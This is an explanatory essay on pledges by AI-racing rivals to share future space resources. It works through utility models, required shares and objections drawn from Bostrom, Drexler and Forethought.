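# Promising to share space resources as a way to calm AI races

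## The proposal and the argument behind it

Under a sharing pledge, rivals in a race to build advanced AI each promise that, if they win, they will give the others a stated share of the resources humanity could one day reach in space. They make this promise before anyone knows who will win. Supporters hope that a party with a guaranteed share will fear losing less and so have less reason to rush and cut corners on safety.

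Suppose the United States and China each think they have an even chance of being first to build AI so capable that its owner could dominate the other country. Without an agreement, each would end up with either nearly everything or nearly nothing. Now suppose they sign a treaty that requires the winner to give the loser the rights to 40% of the stars that the winner's spacecraft reach. Each gives up part of a prize it might never have won and gains insurance against the outcome it fears most. The 40% is only an illustration, but the two countries and the even odds come from the main example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very capable AI. Companies or coalitions of states could sign something similar.

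An AI race is a contest in which states or companies hurry to build the most capable AI first, sacrificing some safety to do so. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that developers in a race may spend less on safety research and refuse to take the time to install and test ways of controlling their systems. They may also reject any control method that uses a lot of computing power or makes the system perform worse.

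The prize in such a race is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom and his co-authors think that early versions might quickly build better ones. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if growth keeps speeding up, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everybody follows the same path. Whoever gets there first might therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly everything if they choose. All of this is conjecture, and Bostrom and his co-authors assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence will arrive this century.

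AI races are a current concern in late 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. The same month, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

### How much there is to share

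The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Even the Sun's output, which people could start collecting without leaving the Solar System, is far greater than the energy they use today. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. MacAskill and Moorhouse print "two-billionths", which is about four times too high. They also estimate that the energy humans produce equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Combining the corrected fraction with this estimate puts the Sun's output at something like twenty trillion times humanity's.

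Beyond the Solar System, Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰, a range they take from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, "Eternity in Six Hours". The low end is more than a hundred million stars for every person now alive. They estimate that these stars could support roughly 10³⁵ biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe, or at least 10⁵⁸ if the minds ran on computers. Bostrom had reached the second figure earlier, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), by estimating the available computation, which *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, gives as at least 10⁸⁵ operations.

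The range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ depends on two assumptions. The first is that someone will build probes that can travel between galaxies at a decent fraction of the speed of light, then use local materials to set up an industry and launch more probes. Bostrom and his co-authors expect such probes within some years of strong superintelligence. The second assumption is that the observable universe holds no other intelligent civilisation. If there is one, it may already own part of the endowment.

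MacAskill and Moorhouse give a higher count, about 10 billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars each. That makes 10²¹ stars, ten times the top of the older range and a thousand times the bottom. Their count may be higher partly because they picture probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light. They calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to that speed, one for each galaxy, would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute.

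Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth now can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light, and more galaxies pass that limit over time. Toby Ord works through the consequences in "The Edges of Our Universe" (2021). A decade or two of delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies, so a patient party would have little reason to rush unless it thought a rival would take them first.

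Collecting the endowment would also be very slow. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light would reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. Most of what a pledge hands out would therefore go unused for an extremely long time, so it is unclear why a government should care about it. Bostrom and his co-authors have a partial answer. If superintelligence soon makes very long lives possible, people who expect this may start to care about distant benefits because they might be alive to enjoy them. It would be hard to persuade a finance ministry to reason this way. A pledge that counted the Sun's output as well as distant galaxies would depend less on this argument.

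The division may also be hard to revise once settlement begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that a star system is easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settles it first can keep it, and the initial allocation lasts indefinitely. Similarly, the first country to reach the Solar System's resources could come to dwarf its rivals without attacking them or making them poorer.

### Where the idea comes from

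The proposal combines older ideas, most of which appear in the part of *Superintelligence* on collaboration. According to *Superintelligence 28*, the same reading group's summary of that part, Bostrom warned that if several projects come close to success and the first stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. He thought that collaboration could prevent this and would also spread the benefits more evenly. He expected compromise over the benefits to be easier than it looks, because people have diminishing returns to resources, meaning each further unit is worth less to them than the one before. But he thought returns might diminish less in future, if money can buy more time. Today a very rich person runs out of time to enjoy more entertainment.

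Bostrom also thought it best to agree early, while nobody knows who will gain most, but he saw that hardly anybody takes the matter seriously enough to negotiate at that stage. In the meantime, he settled for proposing the general principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals.

In a paper they began in 2016 and had largely finished by 2018, Bostrom and colleagues argue that uncertainty about advanced AI is a reason to insure against losing out. Nobody is sure when it will come, where, or who will build it, and most actors value extra wealth less as they get richer. Nearly all of them would therefore benefit from a scheme that redistributes some of the gains. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the same is true of power, since most people would rather be certain of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and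 a 90% chance of running none.

They add that generosity gets cheaper as wealth grows. If the world economy became 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. If a state that rich gave 0.1% of its income instead of nothing, it would matter enormously to everybody else, but raising the share from 1% to 10% might hardly matter. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. They discuss AI races in a separate part of the paper, where the remedies they consider are better global governance and, in extreme cases, letting one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage so that it can stabilise the world.

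Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, based his argument on the risk of conflict. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at a London conference, Drexler (2018) asked his audience to imagine that resources were about to grow a thousandfold. He argued that taking everything would then be only slightly better than taking a reasonable share, while trying to take everything would start fights that would not otherwise happen. Given that risk, he concluded, trying to take everything is the worse choice. He wanted people to work out draft agreements in unofficial talks, so that governments would have them ready when progress in AI discredited business as usual. He did not propose a treaty on space resources. He returned to the argument in an essay with the same title, Drexler (2024).

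In their March 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China making a binding agreement that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guarantee of 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. Elsewhere in the paper, they similarly say that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

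The second comparison comes in a passage on how to slow down an intelligence explosion, the runaway phase in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. This passage explicitly links sharing to racing. A power with a comfortable lead would have room to proceed carefully, and its rivals might accept that lead if it could credibly promise to share power and benefits afterwards instead of crushing them. The side that expects to win makes the promise so that the other side will be willing to stay behind, which differs a little from two equals both slowing down.

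The fullest treatment so far is the paper of 13 March 2026. Its author is evidently Moorhouse again, since the forum post announcing it, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), presents the paper's argument in the first person, and "finm" fits Fin Moorhouse. He disputes the common view that the world should put off all lasting agreements until after an intelligence explosion, when everybody will understand more. Some bargains are possible only while the parties are uncertain, just as a homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes. In his worked example of dividing 10,000 units of resources, two evenly matched powers would each prefer any guarantee above 1% of the total to gambling on the outcome.

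Forethought's paper ranks deals of this kind between major powers as both the most promising and the least tractable of the early agreements it considers. It favours them mainly as insurance and because they could lead to a future with more than one political system. Reducing racing is a minor part of its case. In the comments on the announcement by Forethought and finm, OscarD listed less racing among the benefits of a related plan, in which two countries would build a single superintelligence together. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, objected that countries able to cooperate that closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe.

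### The four premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from their work, it runs as follows.

1. The resources are vast. A civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use many orders of magnitude more than any party to an AI race holds today.
2. A share is therefore worth nearly as much as the whole. A party that receives a sizeable fraction of the cosmic endowment gets almost all the benefit that it would have got from receiving everything.
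3. A smaller win-lose gap means less racing. The win-lose gap is the difference, in a party's own utility (that is, by its own measure of how good an outcome is), between winning the race and losing it. Parties take risks with safety because the gap is large, and they will take fewer if it shrinks.
4. The promise will be believed. Each party expects that the winner, whoever it is, will hand over the share.

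If all four hold, a sharing pledge that rivals sign early enough would make an AI race slower and safer.

The first premise is the best supported, at least if we assume superintelligence and the technology it might bring. Estimates of the number of stars differ by a factor of a thousand, but this hardly matters here, because 1% of the lowest is still ten million billion.

The "therefore" in the second premise depends on how the parties value resources, as well as on how many resources space contains. In the 20% example, a guaranteed 20% and a 20% chance of everything come to the same amount on average, so a party that prefers the guarantee must dislike the gamble itself. Diminishing returns would explain the dislike, because the first fifth of the stars would be worth more to that party than a fifth of the value of all of them. A party with linear values, for which twice the resources are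 always twice as good, has no such preference. It values 40% of the endowment at 40% of the value of the whole, whether there are a hundred stars or 10²¹.

The third premise moves the argument from what parties value to how they will behave. A pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing because the loser gets the promised share on top of what it would have had without sharing, while the winner keeps everything else. If the second premise is right, the loser gains a great deal and the winner gives up little, so most of the gap closes. But space resources are only part of what a state stands to lose. A promised share of them would do little to reassure a government that expects defeat to end its independence on Earth, which is a reason to take seriously the promise of sovereignty in MacAskill and Moorhouse's version.

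The third premise depends on the fourth, because each party acts on the gap it expects. A country that thinks the winner will break the treaty expects the same gap as before and has the same reason to race. Straight after their remark about the 20%, MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the winner no longer has an incentive to share once superintelligence exists. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides now prefer fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it. But Forethought argues that a deal need not be certain to hold to be worth signing, and a country that gives the winner an even chance of keeping its word has something to hope for that it did not have before.

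## Why a guaranteed share can be worth nearly as much as winning everything

The second premise, that a share is worth nearly as much as the whole, depends on how quickly a party's returns diminish. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns each amount of resources a number for how good it is to have that amount. The function is a straight line for a party with linear values. For a party with diminishing returns, it is a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens, so the party will often prefer a smaller guaranteed amount to a gamble that yields more on average.

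Drexler and Forethought both use the logarithm as their main example of such a curve. The base-10 logarithm of 1, 10, 100 and so on is the number of zeros, so 1 unit of resources is worth 0 points, 100 units are worth 2 and 10,000 are worth 4. Every tenfold increase adds one point, and every doubling adds about 0.3, wherever it starts. Drexler notes that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth exactly as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A party with linear values would value the second gain a thousand times as much as the first.

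### Drexler's comparison

In the diagrams for his talk, Drexler divides one unit of resources between two parties, A and B. While the total stays fixed, whatever A gains, B loses. Suppose each starts with half and the total grows by 50%, to 1.5 units. If A takes 90% of that, B has 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had before. B would do better if A took all the growth and left B its original half unit. But if the total grows a thousandfold and A takes 90%, B gets 100 units, which is 200 times what it would have if it kept only its original half unit.

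A larger expansion gives A more reason to settle for half, because A has more to lose by trying for a larger share. Suppose A can have half for certain, or can try for 90% and drop back to its original half unit if it fails. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies A's holding by 1.8, which adds about 0.26 points on the logarithmic scale after either a 50% or a thousandfold expansion. After the 50% expansion, the certain half is worth only 0.18 points more than failure, so A should try if its chance of success is better than 41%. After the thousandfold expansion, the certain half is worth 3 points more than failure, so A should try only if its chance is better than 92%.

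Drexler draws the curves but doesn't calculate these odds, which are consistent with his warning that greed would start fights. Failure could also leave a side much worse off than when it started, since a war might destroy both sides.

He suspects that extra money loses value even faster than the logarithm implies. He thinks most people on $100,000 a year would care far more about reaching $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although the two gains are equal on a logarithmic scale. He has no survey to support this, but it is hard to disagree when it comes to personal spending. A government might be different, because it has ambitions as well as living costs.

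The comparison also requires A and B to make a single decision about the whole expansion from their present position, which Drexler says is important to his argument. At the world's usual growth rate, which he puts at around 3.5% a year, the total takes about 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Governments that bargained afresh every dozen years would face only the small expansion each time, with good reason to grab what they could. A pledge that they sign in advance meets this requirement because it covers the whole expansion in one decision. But the winner will have to honour it from a different position, when it already holds the resources.

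Drexler's essay adds that sharing is easier because some desires have a natural limit and because people can copy information without taking it from anyone. A larger total does little, however, for someone who mainly wants to outrank a rival or have power over them. Drexler thinks great wealth for everyone would somewhat soften the competition for status, but he doesn't resolve the problem of people who want power over others.

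### The 10,000-unit model

Forethought models a race between the United States and China, each of which now controls 10 units of resources. If they make no deal, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other drops to 1. That 1 unit is the fallback, which is what a party has left if it loses the race and nobody shares. Both sides have logarithmic utility and agree on each side's odds of winning.

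At even odds, each side has a 50% chance of 4 points and a 50% chance of 0, so racing is worth 2 points. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2 points. Economists call those 100 units the certainty equivalent of the gamble, the guaranteed amount that a party values as much as the gamble itself. Those 100 units are 1% of all the resources, so 1% is the required share, meaning the smallest guaranteed share worth accepting.

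The gamble yields about 5,000 units on average, fifty times its certainty equivalent. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, worth 3.7 points. On these assumptions, that is about 92% of the 4 points for winning everything.

The two sides need only 200 units between them to prefer a deal to a race, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. Forethought calls this the surplus. When the odds are uneven, a side with probability p of winning values the race at 4p points, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units. The favourite therefore asks for much more, while the weaker side will accept very little.

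| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept (units) | Least the weaker side would accept (units) | Surplus (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Half the total is worth 3.7 points and all of it is worth 4, so a favourite with probability p of winning accepts an even split as long as 4p is no more than 3.7, which means a chance of up to about 92%. Both sides would therefore accept an even split at any odds between roughly 8% and 92%. Some deal exists at any odds short of certainty, but at 99% it must give the favourite at least 91% of everything.

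This model supports the looser comparisons that MacAskill and Moorhouse made in their 2025 paper for Forethought. A 20% chance of winning everything is worth as much as a certain 6.3 units, while a guaranteed 20% share is 2,000 units. For a leader with an 80% chance, they concluded that sharing "should strongly be in the leader's national self-interest". In the model, the leader's gamble is worth as much as a certain 1,585 units, while a guaranteed 80% share is 8,000. Both sides would therefore be far better off with an 80–20 deal than with a race.

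A deal that beats racing can still leave a party worse off than it is today. Once its rival's chance of winning rises above 75%, the weaker side would accept less than the 10 units it already owns. At 90%, it would rather accept 3 units than race. A government would have trouble presenting that to its public as insurance. The model gives only the range of splits that both sides would accept. Whether the weaker side gets 3 units or 3,000 depends on how they bargain.

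### Why an early deal has more to divide

Forethought argues that rivals should sign as early as possible, because the surplus tends to shrink as they learn who is likely to win. The surplus is largest at even odds, so any news can only reduce it from there. If one side is already ahead, news might bring the odds back towards even and increase the surplus, so the argument for signing early is less direct in that case.

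Rational parties cannot expect the odds to drift in a known direction. If both sides expected America's chance of winning to rise from 80% to 85% by next year, they would put it at 85% now. Possible rises and falls must balance out on average, so the best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

Forethought then relies on the surplus falling faster and faster as the odds move away from even. Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance of winning, where the surplus is 8,409 units, and next month's news is equally likely to raise that chance to 90% or lower it to 70%. The surplus would be 6,016 units at 90% and 9,353 at 70%. The average is 7,685, about 724 units less than today's surplus.

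If the two sides always split the surplus evenly, the favourite has reason to hold out for a stronger position, while the weaker side wants to sign now. Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer the favourite a bit more to sign today, leaving both better off than if they had waited.

That is correct, but delay does less harm than the shrinking surplus suggests. Forethought describes the lost surplus as destroyed, but the two sides will still have 10,000 units to divide if they sign next month. The surplus shrinks because their certainty equivalents for racing rise on average. In the example above, with an even split of whatever surplus remains, the prospect of next month's deal is worth 6,091 units for certain to the favourite and 3,759 to the weaker side, about 150 units less than the total. Both would therefore prefer an immediate deal of 6,150 and 3,850, but the gain is only 1.5%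 of the resources. The greater danger in waiting is that one side wins the race before they sign a deal.

Forethought gives another reason for agreeing early, from the philosophy of fair choice. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing how to arrange society without knowing which place in it they would occupy. He showed that if they all maximise expected utility, they will agree on the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar set-up but thought people would look after whoever ended up worst off. Rivals who don't yet know who will win are in a similar position, because each has to consider how the terms would treat it if it lost. Once they know, the stronger side can dictate the terms. Forethought admits that the analogy is imperfect, since the US and China already know a lot about their own strength.

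The calculation about timing assumes that both sides have the same estimate of the odds and revise it in the same rational way when they get news. Rival governments may not, because they keep secrets and each may overrate its own laboratories. Some overconfidence does not rule out a deal. If each side believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each will demand at least 3,981 units, and the two demands still fit within 10,000. If each believes it has a 95% chance, they will demand at least 12,619 units between them, and no split can satisfy both. A deal becomes impossible when both sides put their chances slightly above 92%.

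Disagreement is a bigger problem for the case for signing early. A government that thinks its rival underrates it will expect future news to correct the mistake, and so will expect better terms later. Forethought's argument relies on good and bad news balancing out, which neither side would then expect.

### Whether size alone makes sharing cheap

The examples so far have used a total of 10,000 units, which is tiny compared with the cosmic endowment. Whether a larger total would further reduce the loss from sharing depends on the shape of the utility curve.

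Forethought gives a smaller example with a gentler utility curve, the square root. One of two parties will get 100 units and the other 25, with equal chances either way. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of 7.5, the average of the square roots of 100 and 25. Getting 56.25 units for certain would give the same utility, so that amount is each party's certainty equivalent. If they agree to split the total evenly whatever happens, each gets 62.5 units and a utility of 7.91. Both gain because, by Jensen's inequality, a party whose utility curve flattens always prefers the average amount for certain to the gamble. But the deal gives each party only about a ninth more than its certainty equivalent, while an even split in the logarithmic race gives each side fifty times its certainty equivalent.

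The square-root example differs from the race in both the size of the gamble and the curve. To see which difference matters, one can change the total and the curve separately, keeping the rest of the race as Forethought describes it, with a fallback of 1 unit. Forethought does not publish this comparison, but a little algebra extends its model to cover it.

With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is the total raised to the power p, multiplied by the fallback raised to the power 1 − p, where p is the chance of winning. Dividing by the total gives a simple formula:

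required share = (fallback ÷ total)^(1 − p)

At even odds, the guaranteed share a side requires is the square root of the ratio of the fallback to the total. With a fallback of one unit, that is 1% of 10,000 units, or one ten-billionth of 10²⁰ units. A larger total also reduces the share the favourite requires. A side with a 90% chance of winning requires 40% of 10,000 units but only 1% of 10²⁰.

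If utility is the square root of resources, the share that evenly matched rivals require barely changes as the total grows. It is 25.5% for 10,000 units and approaches 25% for larger totals. More generally, the required share approaches p squared, where p is the chance of winning, so a side with a 90% chance will always want at least 81%. With linear utility, the required share is the chance of winning plus a tiny amount for the fallback, so it stays at about 50% for evenly matched rivals.

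The table also includes a curve that flattens faster than the logarithm, where utility is 1 − 1/x and x is the amount a party has. On this curve, utility stays below 1 however large x gets. The last column compares the utility of half the total with the utility of all of it, counting the fallback as zero.

| Utility | Required share of 10,000 units, even odds | Required share of 10²⁰ units, even odds | Value of half of 10²⁰ units, compared with all of them |
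|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Square root | 25.5% | 25% | 71% |
| Logarithm | 1% | one part in 10¹⁰ | 98.5% |
| One minus one divided by the amount | 0.02% | two parts in 10²⁰ | almost 100% |

With a square-root curve, a quarter of the total is worth half as much as the whole, whether the total is 10,000 units or 10²⁰. A party with this curve would value any percentage the same, relative to the whole, if the universe were a million times larger. With a base-10 logarithm, 1% of the total is always worth 2 points less than the whole, but the value of the whole grows with the total. The 2-point gap is half of the 4 points that 10,000 units are worth, but only a tenth of the 20 points that 10²⁰ units are worth.

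All four curves belong to a family that economists often use to describe attitudes to risk. Within this family, the required share keeps falling towards zero as the total grows only if returns diminish at least as fast as they do with the logarithm. With any gentler curve, the share levels off at a floor. This floor can be very low. For a party whose utility is the tenth root of its resources, it is about 0.1% at even odds. Such a party would happily share, but its willingness has little to do with the number of galaxies, because past a certain point more of them would not increase it.

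The vastness of space resources gives much less support than it seems to for the claim that a share is nearly as good as the whole. That claim holds only for parties whose returns diminish very quickly, and nobody has measured anyone's preferences over amounts that differ by a factor of 10²⁰. Drexler's guess about personal spending suggests a utility curve at least as flat as the logarithm. *Superintelligence 28* reports Bostrom's worry that future wealth might buy extra time, which suggests a straighter curve because a party could always find a use for more resources. A party with linear values, as some moral views imply, would gain nothing from the insurance that a guaranteed share provides.

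A party with linear values might still sign for Drexler's other reason, the danger of conflict. Suppose two such rivals are evenly matched and think that racing has a 10% chance of ruining the prize for both. Each then expects about 4,500 units from the race instead of 5,000. That leaves about 1,000 units to bargain over, all of which come from avoiding the damage. This surplus is always about a tenth of the total, however large the prize.

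### How much depends on the fallback

The logarithmic result is also sensitive to how much a party expects to have if it loses. In Forethought's model, the loser keeps a tenth of the 10 units it has today. If it could keep all 10, the share of 10,000 units it would require at even odds would rise from 1% to 3.2%. If it expected to have 100 units after losing, it would require 10%.

A party that expects decent treatment if it loses needs less insurance, so it asks for more to give up its chance of winning. This complicates any treaty that also protects the loser's existing territory, because a government that thought it would keep its territory even without the sharing pledge would demand a larger share of space in return for signing. The effect is small if the total is large enough. With 10²⁰ units at stake, raising what the loser would keep without the pledge from 1 unit to 10 raises the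 required share from one part in ten billion to about three parts in ten billion.

The formula gives implausible results for very small shares. The logarithm falls without limit as resources approach zero, so a party with even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything would accept any guaranteed share, however small, to remove that risk. No government behaves like this. States with nuclear weapons, for example, live with some risk of total ruin and do not give up everything else to remove it. The logarithm may be a fair guide to the difference between a large share and an enormous one, but it probably exaggerates how much a party would give up to avoid the worst outcomes.

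### When a tiny share is enough

Bostrom and colleagues give a different argument that sharing requires little sacrifice, based on what the recipients want. Some people have resource-satiable values, meaning values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. The larger the total, the smaller the fraction the winner must give up to provide that amount, however the winner values additional resources.

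An income of $40,000 for everyone, the figure Bostrom and colleagues use, would cost about $300 trillion a year for the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, or 5% of a $6 quadrillion economy. The world economy would need to double roughly six times to reach that size. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about two centuries. But Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that once machines match human intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month. Another thousandfold growth after that would reduce the cost of the same incomes to 0.005% of output.

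They don't think giving away 5% is unrealistic. They estimate that the ten richest Americans give at twice that rate on average.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate epsilon-magnanimity, or minimal generosity, with a government planner who cares mostly about people who want to eat meat and very slightly about animals. While the economy is small, the planner allows factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. As the economy grows, the planner eventually starts to discourage it. A planner who cared more about animals would have acted sooner, but this makes little difference in a rich enough economy. Only a planner who did not care about animals at all would never act. Likewise, a very rich winner would need to be only slightly generous.

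A winner might give a little to others because it is unsure which moral views are right and so chooses to honour several that it doubts. It may also want to be charitable, or at least not to behave like "a complete jerk". Bostrom and colleagues think a future shared in this way could come about if many parties each keep some influence over it, or if one extremely powerful party happens to be slightly generous. A sharing pledge is an example of the first route, because everyone who holds a share can use it for what they value.

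A winner whose values are linear in resources loses only 0.1% of what it cares about by giving away 0.1% of its resources, so the gift is a small loss even without diminishing returns. The gift's value to the recipient depends on what they want. Someone who wants a comfortable life gets nearly everything they hoped for, while a rival with linear values gets only a thousandth of what they hoped for.

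Bostrom and colleagues also limit the argument to values that nobody directly opposes and that lose out only because resources are scarce. A basic income for everyone probably qualifies, but the survival of a rival's political system might not, because a winner that thinks the system is evil could refuse to support it even if doing so would take very few resources.

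## Parties for whom a share is not enough

A party might refuse to share because it is hostile to a rival's way of life, wants ever more resources, wants to stay ahead of its rival, or fears an invasion that owning distant stars would not prevent. Diminishing returns on resources don't make a deal easy in any of these cases.

### Linear values

A total utilitarian thinks the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing. Two similar galaxies can support twice as many happy lives as one, so a total utilitarian values them twice as much. A religious or political movement that wants as many followers as possible would value galaxies in the same way. Two evenly matched parties with such values would each demand about half of everything, which leaves nothing to bargain over.

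Few people describe their own wishes like this, and most politicians presumably want things that a single planet can supply. But wealth changes what people spend money on. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers decision-makers millions or even billions of times richer than today's. They would soon satisfy the wants that have steeply diminishing returns and spend the rest on wants whose returns diminish most slowly. Those wants may well be linear, and they need not be altruistic. Somebody might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies just to own them, or build more and more shrines to themselves.

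Even a very weak linear preference for resources can dominate at this scale. Suppose a party's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, plus one extra point for every 10¹⁵ units it holds. With 10,000 units at stake, the extra term adds a hundred-billionth of a point, so the party behaves like the two powers in Forethought's model and accepts any guaranteed share above 1% at even odds. With 10²⁰ units at stake, the logarithm adds 20 points and the linear term adds 100,000. The same party now requires about 50%, so a bigger universe makes it harder to satisfy with a share.

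MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They take this as a weak sign that getting richer will not make people much more altruistic. It doesn't show whether billionaires still get anything they value from the other 94%.

The danger of conflict can still persuade a party to share even when a share is not enough for it. Forethought points out that timing also matters. People with a mixture of wants might accept terms today that satisfy their ordinary wants, but once very rich, they would care only about getting more. That favours an early deal, unless they foresee the change and ask for more in advance.

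### Rank and relative power

Only one country can be the most powerful in the world, even if resources increase a thousandfold. Economists call a good positional if its value depends on having more of it than other people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe the pleasure people get from relative status or from power over others as "structurally scarce".

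Suppose two states care only about rank, and each values coming out ahead at 1 point, a tie at half a point and falling behind at 0. However they divide the stars, their points add up to 1. If each is equally likely to come out ahead in a race, racing is worth half a point to each, and no division can give both more. A state with a 60% chance of coming out ahead would reject a tie.

However, hating to be behind is different from wanting to be ahead, and it makes an even split more attractive. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of how much people care about inequality between themselves and others. On average, people lose 0.47 points of utility for each unit they are behind someone else and 0.33 points for each unit they are ahead.

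Suppose two evenly matched parties with those averages, and otherwise linear values, are racing for 100 units. Winning everything is worth 67 points to each and losing everything is worth −47, so racing is worth 10 on average. An even split is worth 50. Each party would accept any guaranteed share above about 29%, whereas a party with ordinary linear values would require 50%. Lopsided deals are still unattractive, because a party offered less than about 24% would prefer that neither side had anything.

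These averages describe individuals, and the people who rise to lead governments may enjoy being ahead more than most. Rival countries might satisfy their national pride by leading in different things, such as science or the size of their territory, but this would not satisfy military planners who compare missile counts.

### Safety on Earth

A government that fears conquest wants its country to survive the next ten years. A promised share of galaxies that probes will reach in billions of years doesn't help with that, and the country couldn't collect its share if it no longer existed.

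Suppose a government values its independence at 90 points and the whole cosmic endowment at 10, but its returns diminish so fast that half the endowment is worth 9. Without a pledge, winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth nothing. With a pledge to split the endowment evenly, winning is worth 99 and losing is worth 9. The loser now gets nearly all the value that space resources could provide, yet the gap between winning and losing has fallen only from 100 points to 90.

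Nearby space resources do affect security. A state could use its share of the Sun's output to build defences, but its rival could use its own share to build weapons. A frightened state might therefore prefer a deal in which both sides get less. One precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear weapons. Forethought cites it as a case of rivals staying vulnerable so that neither would gain by attacking. A pledge on this model would have to keep military power in balance while both sides grew, which is much harder than dividing up the stars.

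The best reply is that both sides can be safe at once, even though they can't both rank first. A power with millions of galaxies loses almost no resources by leaving one country on Earth alone. But it has to give up the ability to dominate that country, or at least persuade the country that it will never use that ability.

### Opposed values

Suppose country A believes that country B would use its galaxies to run vast numbers of suffering digital minds, meaning conscious computer programs. A would then believe that handing over any star to B does harm.

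While the race is still on, refusing to sign does not ensure that B gets no stars. If the two are evenly matched, B has an even chance of taking everything without a deal, so it gets half the stars on average whether or not they sign. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of stars B controls, an even split leaves the expected harm unchanged, and A still gets the insurance for its own goals.

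The calculation changes when B's promised share is larger than its chance of winning. If A has a 90% chance of winning and agrees to an even split, B's expected share rises from 10% to 50%. A favourite that strongly objects to its rival on moral grounds will therefore demand much better terms than one that only wants stars for itself.

The deal can also fail at even odds if A thinks a little evil is nearly as bad as a lot. Say half the stars are enough for A to succeed, which it values at 1 point, and it counts mass suffering in B's territory as a loss of 3 points, whatever its extent. Racing gives A an even chance of 1 or −3, which averages −1. The treaty gives it −2 for certain, so A would rather race. If the loss were half a point, the treaty would be worth 0.5 and racing only 0.25, so A would sign. Forethought describes moral views of the more pessimistic kind, which count good and bad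 separately and limit how much each can matter. On such views, a divided future could reach both limits and be no better than nothing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the problem of threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Even if nobody carries out such threats, people who refuse to make them could lose most of what they own to people who are willing to. A pledge that spreads resources among parties with very different values would also spread the means of making threats.

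Limits on what each party may do with its share would answer part of the objection. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humanity can thrive without creating minds whose lives are worse than any human life, and that avoiding their creation is extremely important on many moral views. They would include limits on the mass production of misery in any compromise, even if this left humans somewhat worse off. Forethought similarly suggests ruling out weapons and other uses that outsiders would regard as serious wrongs.

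Limits like these work when the thing A hates is incidental to B's plans. B might agree not to run suffering minds if it only wanted cheap labour, but it would not agree to give up its religion if that were what A objected to. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) claims, somewhat reassuringly, that most people's values are not directly opposed. That seems right, but the governments most likely to race each other may have values that are more opposed than most people's.

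### Evidence on how people value large gains

Economists use the elasticity of marginal utility to measure how quickly returns diminish. If it is 1, a 1% rise in income reduces the value of an extra dollar by about 1%, and utility is logarithmic. The elasticity is 0 for linear utility and 0.5 for square-root utility.

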